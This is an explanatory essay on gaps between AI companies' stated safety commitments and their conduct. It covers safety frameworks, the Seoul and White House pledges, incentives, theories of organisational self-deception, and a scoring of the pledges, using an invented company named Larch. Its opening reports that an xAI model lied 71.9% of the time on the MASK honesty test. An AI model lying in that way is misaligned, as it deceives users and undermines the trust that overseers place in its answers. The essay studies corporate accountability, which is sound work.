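# Stated values and actual conduct in AI companies: broken promises, self-deception and the attempts to prevent them

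## Stated values, conduct and the promises AI developers make

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety policy that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

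Watchdog groups (Gallagher writes for one, the Midas Project), policy researchers and journalists now study whether AI companies act on their stated values and keep their promises, and why they don't when they fall short. Every industry has such gaps, but they matter more in AI because some of these companies say that their own products could be catastrophic, and ask the public to trust them to build those products anyway. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

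Five companies come up most often. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. xAI makes Grok and has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Meta, which owns Facebook, also develops models. All five build frontier models, meaning models that are among the most capable of their time.

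### Safety frameworks and a worked example

The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, policies that set out how companies test models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

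The if-then commitment is at the core of most frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop it, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if the safeguards need more time.

Suppose a company named Larch is training a language model. Larch's framework contains a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Here the ability is coaching someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen. Larch promises not to release a model that reaches the threshold until hired testers have spent two weeks trying, and failing, to get the coaching out of it. Measuring the ability directly would mean having volunteers make the pathogen, so Larch instead uses a laboratory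 quiz on which human experts average 70%. Because the quiz is easier than the real task, Larch leaves a margin and counts any score above 60% as crossing the threshold.

The first model scores 45%. Larch releases it with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and includes the score. The next model scores 66%, so Larch must now allow two weeks of testing and, if the testers succeed, a delay. The promise to delay is a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. A reader of the second system card should be able to find the score, the threshold and the testers' result, and check them against the framework.

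Larch has discretion at almost every step. Karnofsky points out that a model that looks incapable may do better with different prompts or more tools. A half-hearted test therefore yields a reassuringly low score. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have memorised similar questions. A manager who wants to release the model can therefore argue, and quite possibly believe, that the 66% is mostly memorisation.

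Karnofsky also explains why such promises were easy to agree on. People who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the same commitment, and the second group expects to pay for little beyond the tests. The commitment becomes expensive only when a model has the ability, and by then the company has already paid to develop that model and probably has nothing better to sell.

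### Pledges to governments, and the Seoul text

Voluntary commitments are public pledges, often made to a government, that no law enforces. US companies made a set of these commitments to the White House in 2023. At a British summit that November, four developers agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

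The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the text that critics now cite most. The British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The wording survives in an unofficial copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to do eight things:

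1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explain how it chose them.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what it will do if a model crosses one, going ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the line. "In the extreme", signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
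5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Adhere to the first five points, and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to them.
7. Report publicly on how it is carrying them out, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.
8. Explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking its risks and its compliance.

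The signatories kept considerable discretion. They judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the text puts no number on "sufficient" resources. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons. A company that weakens its framework, even by weakening its promise to stop, has arguably kept to the Seoul text if it explains why. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

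Four more companies signed later. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, as having published none. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

METR also found that only eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development. Those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none, although all four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not bring its risks under the thresholds. Among the companies that did include conditions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by a nonprofit that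 campaigns on AI risk. Some now rely on an escape clause, which lets a company relax a commitment under stated conditions, usually because a competitor has not matched it.

### Governance structures

Some companies have also built promises into their ownership by settling in advance who decides when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A nonprofit foundation controls the business and held an interest in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At Anthropic, an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. But the seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the voting power, according to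 the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

### What pulls the other way

Training and running frontier models takes computing power that companies must order years ahead. Anthropic had nearly $900 billion of such commitments when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). In October the Los Angeles Times had put Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts, some of which run for ten years, at roughly $500 billion. Anthropic must pay for these contracts even if it has no model on sale.

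Investors provide the money that AI companies don't earn in revenue. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was seeking more by November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, plus $26 billion from a group of companies that included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

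Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark that Gallagher quotes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The company also admits in the prospectus that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

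Most of the staff who make these decisions own shares. Anthropic's outstanding employee stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026, at an average exercise price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The shares went on sale in November at $83. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion by June. Anthropic's founders are worth over $20 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a stake worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has none and now regrets it. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* quotes him calling the decision a "big trust-destroying thing".

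When someone at a company like Larch has to decide whether a 66% result is really memorisation, nearly everyone in the room stands to gain financially if the answer is yes. That incentive doesn't prove that anyone gave in to it.

### Six outcomes for a promise

A promise made under these conditions can end in six ways.

- It is broken when the company does what it said it would not do, or misses what it said it would do, and no reasonable reading of the words covers the conduct.
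- It is read narrowly when the company adopts an interpretation, often after the event, under which the promise did not apply.
- It is rewritten when the company changes the text so that the old obligation no longer binds.
- It is left unfunded when the words stand but the company does not supply the people, money or computing power to carry them out.
- It is met in form only when the company delivers the document, committee or test without the substance that made it worth promising.
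- It is kept at a cost when the company does what it said and loses money, time or a customer by it.

Some cases are hard to classify. Gallagher counts xAI's coding model as a case of ignoring the rules, while xAI's own account makes it a narrow reading of them. Which description fits depends on whether the policy's wording left room for an exception. The February 2025 draft of that policy consisted largely of placeholders, which makes it a clear case of form without substance. Rewriting a policy is not always a retreat, since a company that never revised its tests would soon be running useless ones. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023. The February 2026 version is the contested one, because in it Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause.

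A kept promise is informative when the company gives something up to keep it. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. Outsiders learned more about that limit from the refusal than they could from years in which nobody had challenged it.

### Four explanations of a gap

The fact that a company did not do what it said does not show why. One possibility is deliberate deception, in which the people who made or repeated the promise knew that the company would not act on it. When people deceive others about their values in this way, it is usually called hypocrisy. Another possibility is organisational self-deception, in which members of a company sincerely hold a favourable belief about it because they have avoided or discounted contrary evidence. Psychologists and sociologists have several theories of how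 this happens. The company may also have been unable to keep its promise, for example because the chips it needed did not arrive or because a necessary test had not been invented. Or its leaders may honestly have changed their minds, for reasons that would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain.

Deception, inability to deliver, an honest change of mind and self-deception differ mainly in the evidence of who knew what, and when. Deception leaves private messages that contradict public statements from the same week. A company that could not deliver should have records of budget requests, failed attempts and early warnings. A company that honestly changed its mind should have written records of doubts from before the promise became expensive, and some of its revisions should have cost it money while others saved it. Self-deception is the hardest to document because its main trace is something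 missing, such as a test nobody ran. Another sign is an uneven standard of proof, where the company rechecks bad results but accepts good ones at once.

Testimony does not help much in showing whether pressure biased a company's judgement. Karnofsky, who also helped to design Anthropic's framework, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A person would say this whether they had judged fairly or the pressure had biased them. Someone without shares in the company would have to review the test results to find out whether the calls were reasonable.

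It is also hard for outsiders to tell why OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing. In September 2026 Altman said that the company would not list that year because work on AI safety had to get further first, as Dagens PS reported in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. OpenAI also cut its target for private fundraising from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investors' appetite, according to Nairametrics. The delay may have been a sacrifice for safety, a sensible response to a weak market, or both, and the records that would settle the question are inside OpenAI.

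Outsiders seldom see such records. The Seoul text includes an exception for commercial secrets. Former employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta actively enforces one. Four of the nine companies in the institute's index did not return its questionnaire. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its prospectus, citing the quiet period that regulators impose before a share sale.

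AI companies do sometimes give outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR was studying the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. Studying why executives rewrite a policy would require access to their correspondence.

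## How organisations come to believe their own account

Without that correspondence, outsiders have to infer motives from conduct. Sociologists, psychologists and economists have described several ways a company's actions can come to differ from its words without anyone lying, and most of them leave evidence that outsiders can look for.

### Rules kept apart from the work

By the 1970s sociologists had long known that organisations often ignored their own rules. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations had so many rules.

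Meyer and Rowan argue that funders, courts and the public come to expect certain departments, procedures and job titles of any respectable organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not its work improves. But these general rules often don't fit the particular work, so following them closely gets in the way. Rejecting the rules or admitting that they don't fit would cause the organisation to lose the legitimacy it adopted them for, so it keeps them but doesn't make the work follow them. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, goals become vague and inspections turn into ceremonies.

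The arrangement lasts because people assume their colleagues are doing their jobs and overlook oddities to spare one another embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan consider this confidence "in no way fraudulent", and think it may even be the most reasonable way to get people in an awkward position to do good work. A head of safety could sincerely defend in public a policy that is decoupled from the company's practice.

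An outsider can recognise decoupling by what the organisation doesn't measure. The hospitals Meyer and Rowan describe count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. At Larch, the invented company with the 66% quiz score, the equivalent would be a published testing schedule with no example of a test that changed a release. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company whose models never came near a threshold would have the same record.

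A company can also follow its policy exactly without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and argue that it is now more common than the gap between policy and practice. Larch might run the quiz, hire the testers and wait the full two weeks, and still learn little about whether a biology graduate could make the pathogen. When nobody can easily see whether an activity serves its goal, Bromley and Powell expect the organisation to grow more complicated, reform itself perpetually and often divert resources from its core goals. AI safety is a likely case, because the catastrophes that the tests are meant to prevent have not happened and so cannot be used to check the tests. A sign of this gap is that the company keeps adding procedures without evidence that the risk has fallen.

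Finding either gap does not establish the motive behind it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews across 17 multinationals and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, some decoupled deliberately and others drifted into it.

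### The rule people state and the rule they follow

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, described a similar gap inside individuals in *Theory in Practice* (1974). A person's espoused theory is how they say they would act in a given situation. Their theory-in-use is the rule that would let an observer predict what they actually do. People often sincerely believe their espoused theory without being aware of their theory-in-use.

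The gap between stated values and actual conduct persists because closing it is embarrassing. When a decision turns out badly, people change their tactics but not the underlying rule, since examining the rule would expose someone. Argyris later added that groups make such subjects undiscussable, and then make it impossible to discuss that they have done so.

An outsider can find the theory-in-use by ignoring the organisation's statements and asking which simple rule best fits its record. If "release within a month of the nearest competitor" predicts Larch's launch dates better than "release when the tests are passed", the competitor rule is probably the one in use. This works only with a fair number of decisions, because two or three launches will fit almost any rule.

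### When the moral question drops out of view

People may not notice that they have departed from their values because of what the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick call ethical fading, in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and see it as a business or technical matter instead. In *Ethical Fading* (2004), they treat this as self-deception, because people act in their own interest while falsely believing that they have upheld their principles. They name four things that contribute to it: euphemisms, a slippery slope of small decisions, mistakes about what caused what, and the limits of seeing a situation from one's own position.

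*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) describes how people misjudge their own conduct before, during and after a decision. Beforehand, they think about who they would like to be and so predict that they will behave well. When they decide, they ask what makes sense right now, and cues such as money or a possible loss determine how they see the choice. If they don't see it as an ethical choice, they don't apply their values to it, although they still hold them. Afterwards, they remember behaving better than they did.

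The University of Notre Dame's *Ethical Fading* describes a study of ten daycare centres that shows how a change of frame can affect behaviour. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and ended up with roughly twice as many late pick-ups as the centres without fines. The researchers suggested that parents had felt guilty about being late until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

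The evidence that people are *unaware* of the change is weaker. In one experiment that Rees and colleagues cite, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their position more often than those who could win $1. Greed would explain this result just as well, and researchers originally read it that way. In another experiment, by Kern and Chugh, negotiators facing a loss lied more than those facing a gain, but only under time pressure, which suggests a hasty reaction more than a plan. Rees and colleagues propose fading as another explanation of older findings, but they did not run an experiment to distinguish it from greed.

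The best evidence of fading is the language people used at the time. If Larch's staff discussed in January whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but by June discussed only "launch blockers", the moral question may have faded. It had not faded if the June minutes contain the objection and a reply to it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission found that NASA had kept flying for years despite O-ring damage, and that managers had overridden engineers who objected the night before to launching in the cold. The public concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules.

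The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the original records in the National Archives and came to a different view. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) argues that the managers had followed every launch rule and that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct". She attributes it to the normalisation of deviance, by which she means deviance in the hardware. Engineers and managers first took the damage as a sign that the seals were not performing as designed, then reclassified it as acceptable after analysis.

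It began when O-rings came back damaged, though the engineers had expected no damage. Their analysis showed that a second ring would hold if the first failed, so they judged the damage acceptable, and that judgement became the baseline for the next flight. Later warnings were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because flights without damage followed a repair. Others were weak, because the engineers could explain them away as isolated events. The worst damage to date followed three freezing nights in January 1985, but they had no proof that cold was responsible and did not expect such a run of cold again. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this now routine damage as confirmation that they understood the joint. Each decision looked minor, and nobody involved noticed where they were heading.

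Schedule pressure affected the shuttle engineers in a less obvious way than the public supposed. They needed quantitative data to interrupt the schedule, but once NASA had declared the shuttle "operational", they could no longer run the developmental tests that might have produced it. Because they had followed every procedure, they believed they had done everything possible.

A company could come to accept departures from its own safety rules in the same way, if earlier departures did no visible harm. The outward sign is that the company loosens a limit after each breach. An outsider could detect this by comparing the current limit with the first one and ignoring the justification for the latest change, which will usually be reasonable. The company's willingness to stop for other dangers is little evidence against this. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA always halted flights for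 clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but never thoroughly analysed ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

*System Effects* also compares *Challenger* with *Columbia*, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003 after years of treating damage from loose foam as normal. After *Challenger*, the commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Safety staff could not run their own tests, and senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid the seriousness of the problem even though nobody was concealing it.

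### Whether an organisation can deceive itself

Philosophers disagree about what self-deception is, even in one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition: someone seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, because of a motive or emotion, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

Self-deception is puzzling if it means lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth, so a self-deceiver would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. Some philosophers conclude that literal self-deception is impossible. Others, including Donald Davidson and David Pears, divide the mind into parts that keep the incompatible beliefs separate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that the comparison with lying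 creates the puzzle. In his view, people deceive themselves if a wish biases how they gather and weigh evidence, even if they don't intend it to.

Whether groups can deceive themselves is also disputed. To say that Larch deceived itself may mean only that most of the people who mattered at Larch deceived themselves in the same direction. This is no more mysterious than individual self-deception, and it is enough for asking whether a company's staff sincerely believed a flattering story. A more ambitious claim is that Larch itself held the belief, for instance because its board formally declared a model safe when individual directors had doubts.

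The divisions that Davidson had to suppose in the mind really exist in a company, where one department can hold the bad test result while another signs the public statement. This makes the ambitious claim, that a company can deceive itself, less odd. But poor communication or ordinary ignorance would also keep the result from the people signing the statement. The separation counts as self-deception only if it exists at least partly because the news was unwelcome, as when managers close the team whose results kept delaying releases.

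Self-deception can also help people deceive others. *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, an evolutionary account, includes false stories about one's own intentions among its examples. Founders who believe they would give up profit for safety will recruit cautious researchers more easily than founders who are pretending.

### Bénabou's model of shared denial

The economist Roland Bénabou asked when one person's denial encourages another's. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group of people working on a joint project. They all see the same news about its prospects, which is good with probability *q* and otherwise bad. Each person can accept bad news or suppress it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Each then decides whether to work on the project, at a personal cost *c*. The eventual payoff to each person is:

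payoff = θ × [α × own work + (1 − α) × average work of the others]

Each person either works (1) or doesn't (0). The project's value, θ, is high after good news and low, perhaps negative, after bad news. A share α of each person's payoff depends on their own work. People also enjoy looking forward to a good result and dread a bad one, so while they wait they gain or lose *s* times the payoff they expect. If *s* were zero, nobody would have a reason to deny bad news.

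Suppose that θ is 10 after good news and −10 after bad, α is 0.2, *c* is 1, *q* is 90% and *s* is 0.25. (Bénabou also allows for impatience and for a cost of suppressing news, which this example leaves out.) The news is bad. Mara, who is on the team, can expect these totals:

| | Mara accepts the news | Mara denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The others accept it | 0 | −0.5 |
| The others deny it | −10 | −9 |

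If everyone accepts the news, everyone stops working and nobody loses anything. If Mara alone denies it, she loses 1 by working and eventually another 2. In the meantime she expects 10, and that expectation is worth 2.5 to her. She ends up 0.5 worse off than if she had accepted the news.

Now suppose the others deny the news and carry on. Their work will reduce Mara's total by 8 whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also loses 2 to dread, and her total is −10. If she joins them, she loses 1 by working and eventually another 10, but she has some hope in the meantime. The hope is weaker than before, because Bénabou assumes that people know their own habits. Someone who routinely suppresses bad news can't fully trust the impression that all is well, and falls back on the original 90% odds. Mara therefore expects to gain 8, and the hope this gives her is worth 2. Her total is −9, so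 she now does better by denying the news.

Both situations are stable, so the same team with the same news can settle into realism and lose nothing, or into denial and lose 9 each. Denial spreads because the others' denial makes the truth worse for Mara, and accepting the truth would not let her prevent the damage. If she worked alone and bore the whole loss, she would never choose denial, because it would leave her at −8.5 instead of 0. With these numbers, though, collective denial collapses if *s*, the value placed on hope, is below about 0.19, and collective realism collapses if it is above 0.3.

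The effect reverses when persistence does some good even in bad times, as in a losing sports team. The others' optimism then makes the truth easier to bear, so each member is less inclined to deny it. In a hierarchy, where managers affect workers' fortunes more than the reverse, Bénabou finds that subordinates take their beliefs from the leader.

Bénabou expects denial to be most common in ventures that use new, complex technology and are generally profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies fit the description of the venture well, but their staff can change employers, and many have already sold shares. However, an employee who believes that a catastrophe would reach everyone can't escape it by resigning, and Bénabou extends the same reasoning to global warming. The model shows that shared denial could persist among people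 who each respond sensibly to their situation, but not that any particular company is in denial.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A company may judge the danger accurately and still break its promise to stop. Suppose Larch and a rival, Alder, have both promised to stop if a model crosses their thresholds before the safeguards are ready, and no law enforces either promise. Both now have such a model. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with Larch's first.

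| | Alder stops | Alder continues |
|---|---|---|
| Larch stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Larch continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Larch earns more by continuing, whether or not Alder stops, and the same is true of Alder. So both continue and earn 1, although both would have preferred to stop together and earn 3. Larch's leaders may have been sincere when they made the promise, but Alder's leaders can work through the same table, so the promise gives them no reason to stop.

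A penalty for breaking the promise changes the result. If the penalty is $2 billion and Alder stops, Larch gets 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If Alder continues, Larch gets −1 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so it stops in both cases. A regulator could impose the cost, but so could investors who sue over misleading statements or staff who resign, so a promise can have value even if no regulator enforces it.

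Leaders who care about more than profit face a different problem. If a joint halt were worth 5 to Larch because it averted a disaster, Larch would want to stop, but only if Alder did too. An escape clause puts that preference in writing. It is more believable than an unconditional promise, but it makes Larch's safety policy depend on how Larch judges Alder's behaviour, in which it has $4 billion at stake. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" places Anthropic in the right-hand column.

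### Whether funders would allow it

Some critics of voluntary safety policies argued in 2024 that investors would not tolerate a binding one. Only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can fund frontier models. They will not spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for reasons beyond legal liability, because they could back a less scrupulous developer instead. The critics concluded that a company that wants to stay at the frontier must behave as if it maximised profit, whatever its founders believe, and will discard a safety policy once it becomes inconvenient. This can happen without anyone being cynical, because employees who value their salary, shares and influence will avoid making proposals that the company wouldn't welcome.

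The critics' main example was OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, its principal backer, was ready to hire much of its staff, and Altman returned within days.

This argument is too strong as a general law. Investors put money into OpenAI while it capped their returns, and into Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. A serious accident would also cost them money, so they have selfish reasons to want some caution. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract and still raised $81 billion when it listed. But none of these episodes tested whether funders would tolerate a long halt to a company's main product, which a pause commitment requires. It seems right to judge promises by a narrower version of the argument, that funders will accept those that cost little compared with what they have invested.

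### How a costly threshold distorts the evidence

A company that would lose too much by stopping has a reason to conclude that it doesn't need to. Karnofsky described that pressure at Anthropic, and simple arithmetic shows how it could lead Larch to that conclusion without anyone altering a score.

Suppose that Larch's test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. If Larch always accepts the first result, it misses 20% of dangerous models. Now suppose that Larch accepts the result if the test clears a model, but repeats the test up to twice if it flags one, in case the model had memorised the questions. Larch then holds back a dangerous model only if the test flags it three times in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so Larch now misses about 49%.

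Whether Larch repeats the test depends on how much a bad result would cost it. Suppose a repeat costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of clearing a dangerous model. If delaying the model would cost $2 million, the repeat saves $400,000 on average, which is less than it costs to run. If the delay would cost $100 million, the repeat saves $20 million on average and is financially worth running.

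Each repeat can be honestly justified, because the procedure also cuts false alarms from 20% to under 1%. A fairer procedure would test every model three times and use the majority result, which would reduce both kinds of error to about 10%.

Money can also affect what people believe about a result once they have it. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz in which people were assigned to buy or sell at a future price. The sellers predicted a higher price than the buyers did, although both were paid for accuracy.

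### The objection that these theories fit everything

These theories can explain any conduct after the fact. If Larch breaks its promise, it has decoupled its policy from its work. If it keeps the promise, its compliance is ceremonial. If it rewrites the promise, it is in perpetual reform. The nine versions of Anthropic's framework fit that last description, but they are equally consistent with a company that was learning how to test its models.

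The objection is fair, and we can answer it by saying in advance what would count against each theory in a given case. Decoupling looks wrong if test results have delayed releases, or if safety staff have refused permission and the refusal held. Messages in which people named the harm and went ahead anyway rule out ethical fading and point to hypocrisy. Normalisation of deviance is a poor explanation if a company dropped a limit in a single step the week before a launch. If the people with most at stake judged the risk as accurately as people with nothing at stake, there is no bias for Bénabou's model to explain. A company that stopped while its rivals carried on, with no law requiring it to, would contradict the payoff table.

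Researchers in other fields have used people's choices to test whether they believed their own account. Vaughan points out that if NASA's managers had believed Challenger's morning launch was unsafe, they could have moved it to that afternoon, when forecasters expected between 40 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, which suggests that the managers did not know a crash was coming.

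Share sales by AI company staff are a less useful test, because an employee who sells may want to buy a house, and one who keeps their shares may believe both that the company will prosper and that its product is dangerous.

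## Scoring companies against their White House pledges

Sixteen companies have made the same eight promises to the White House, so outsiders can check every company against the same list. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies undertook to:

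1. Red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangers, using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks.
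6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and how they tested it.
7. Prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight pledges requires a company to hold back a model, whatever the test results. Some of the wording is also very soft, with companies agreeing to "work toward" sharing information and to "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams.

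The promises about particular models covered few models. In July they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier moves with each release, the promises don't cover a model that only equals the best one available. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that in September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. Without that change, a company such as Adobe, which might never build anything stronger than GPT-4, would have promised nothing about any particular model.

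The companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The White House's September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a "bridge to government action". The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody released the companies from their pledges.

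### Turning the pledges into a checklist

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the original wording, and wrote a criterion for each. They scored all sixteen companies on every item, making 480 judgements. They counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the pledges left plenty of room for interpretation even with a criterion for each item.

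The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. Securing the weights matters because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company stores its weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. They gave no credit for general good practice in cybersecurity.

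| | Secure storage | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specify that they covered the model weights. OpenAI had described a service that controls access to its model weights, but had published nothing about an insider-threat programme. The study cites a press report that OpenAI was hiring someone to investigate its own employees, but the report did not count as evidence. Meta had announced that it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no sign that it had started.

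In the headline result, companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Those eleven wrongly include Palantir, which Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default in their detailed tables because it does not develop frontier models. Using that score raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies at zero. It would be more sensible to exclude Palantir. The average is then about 18%, with ten of fifteen companies at zero, so the conclusion barely changes.

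### Who scored well

The companies averaged 53% across all 30 items. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company met the item on helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to give the government non-public information about their models, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

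The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same month as the first pledges. Members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies received two of the 30 points for being members, but that accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap.

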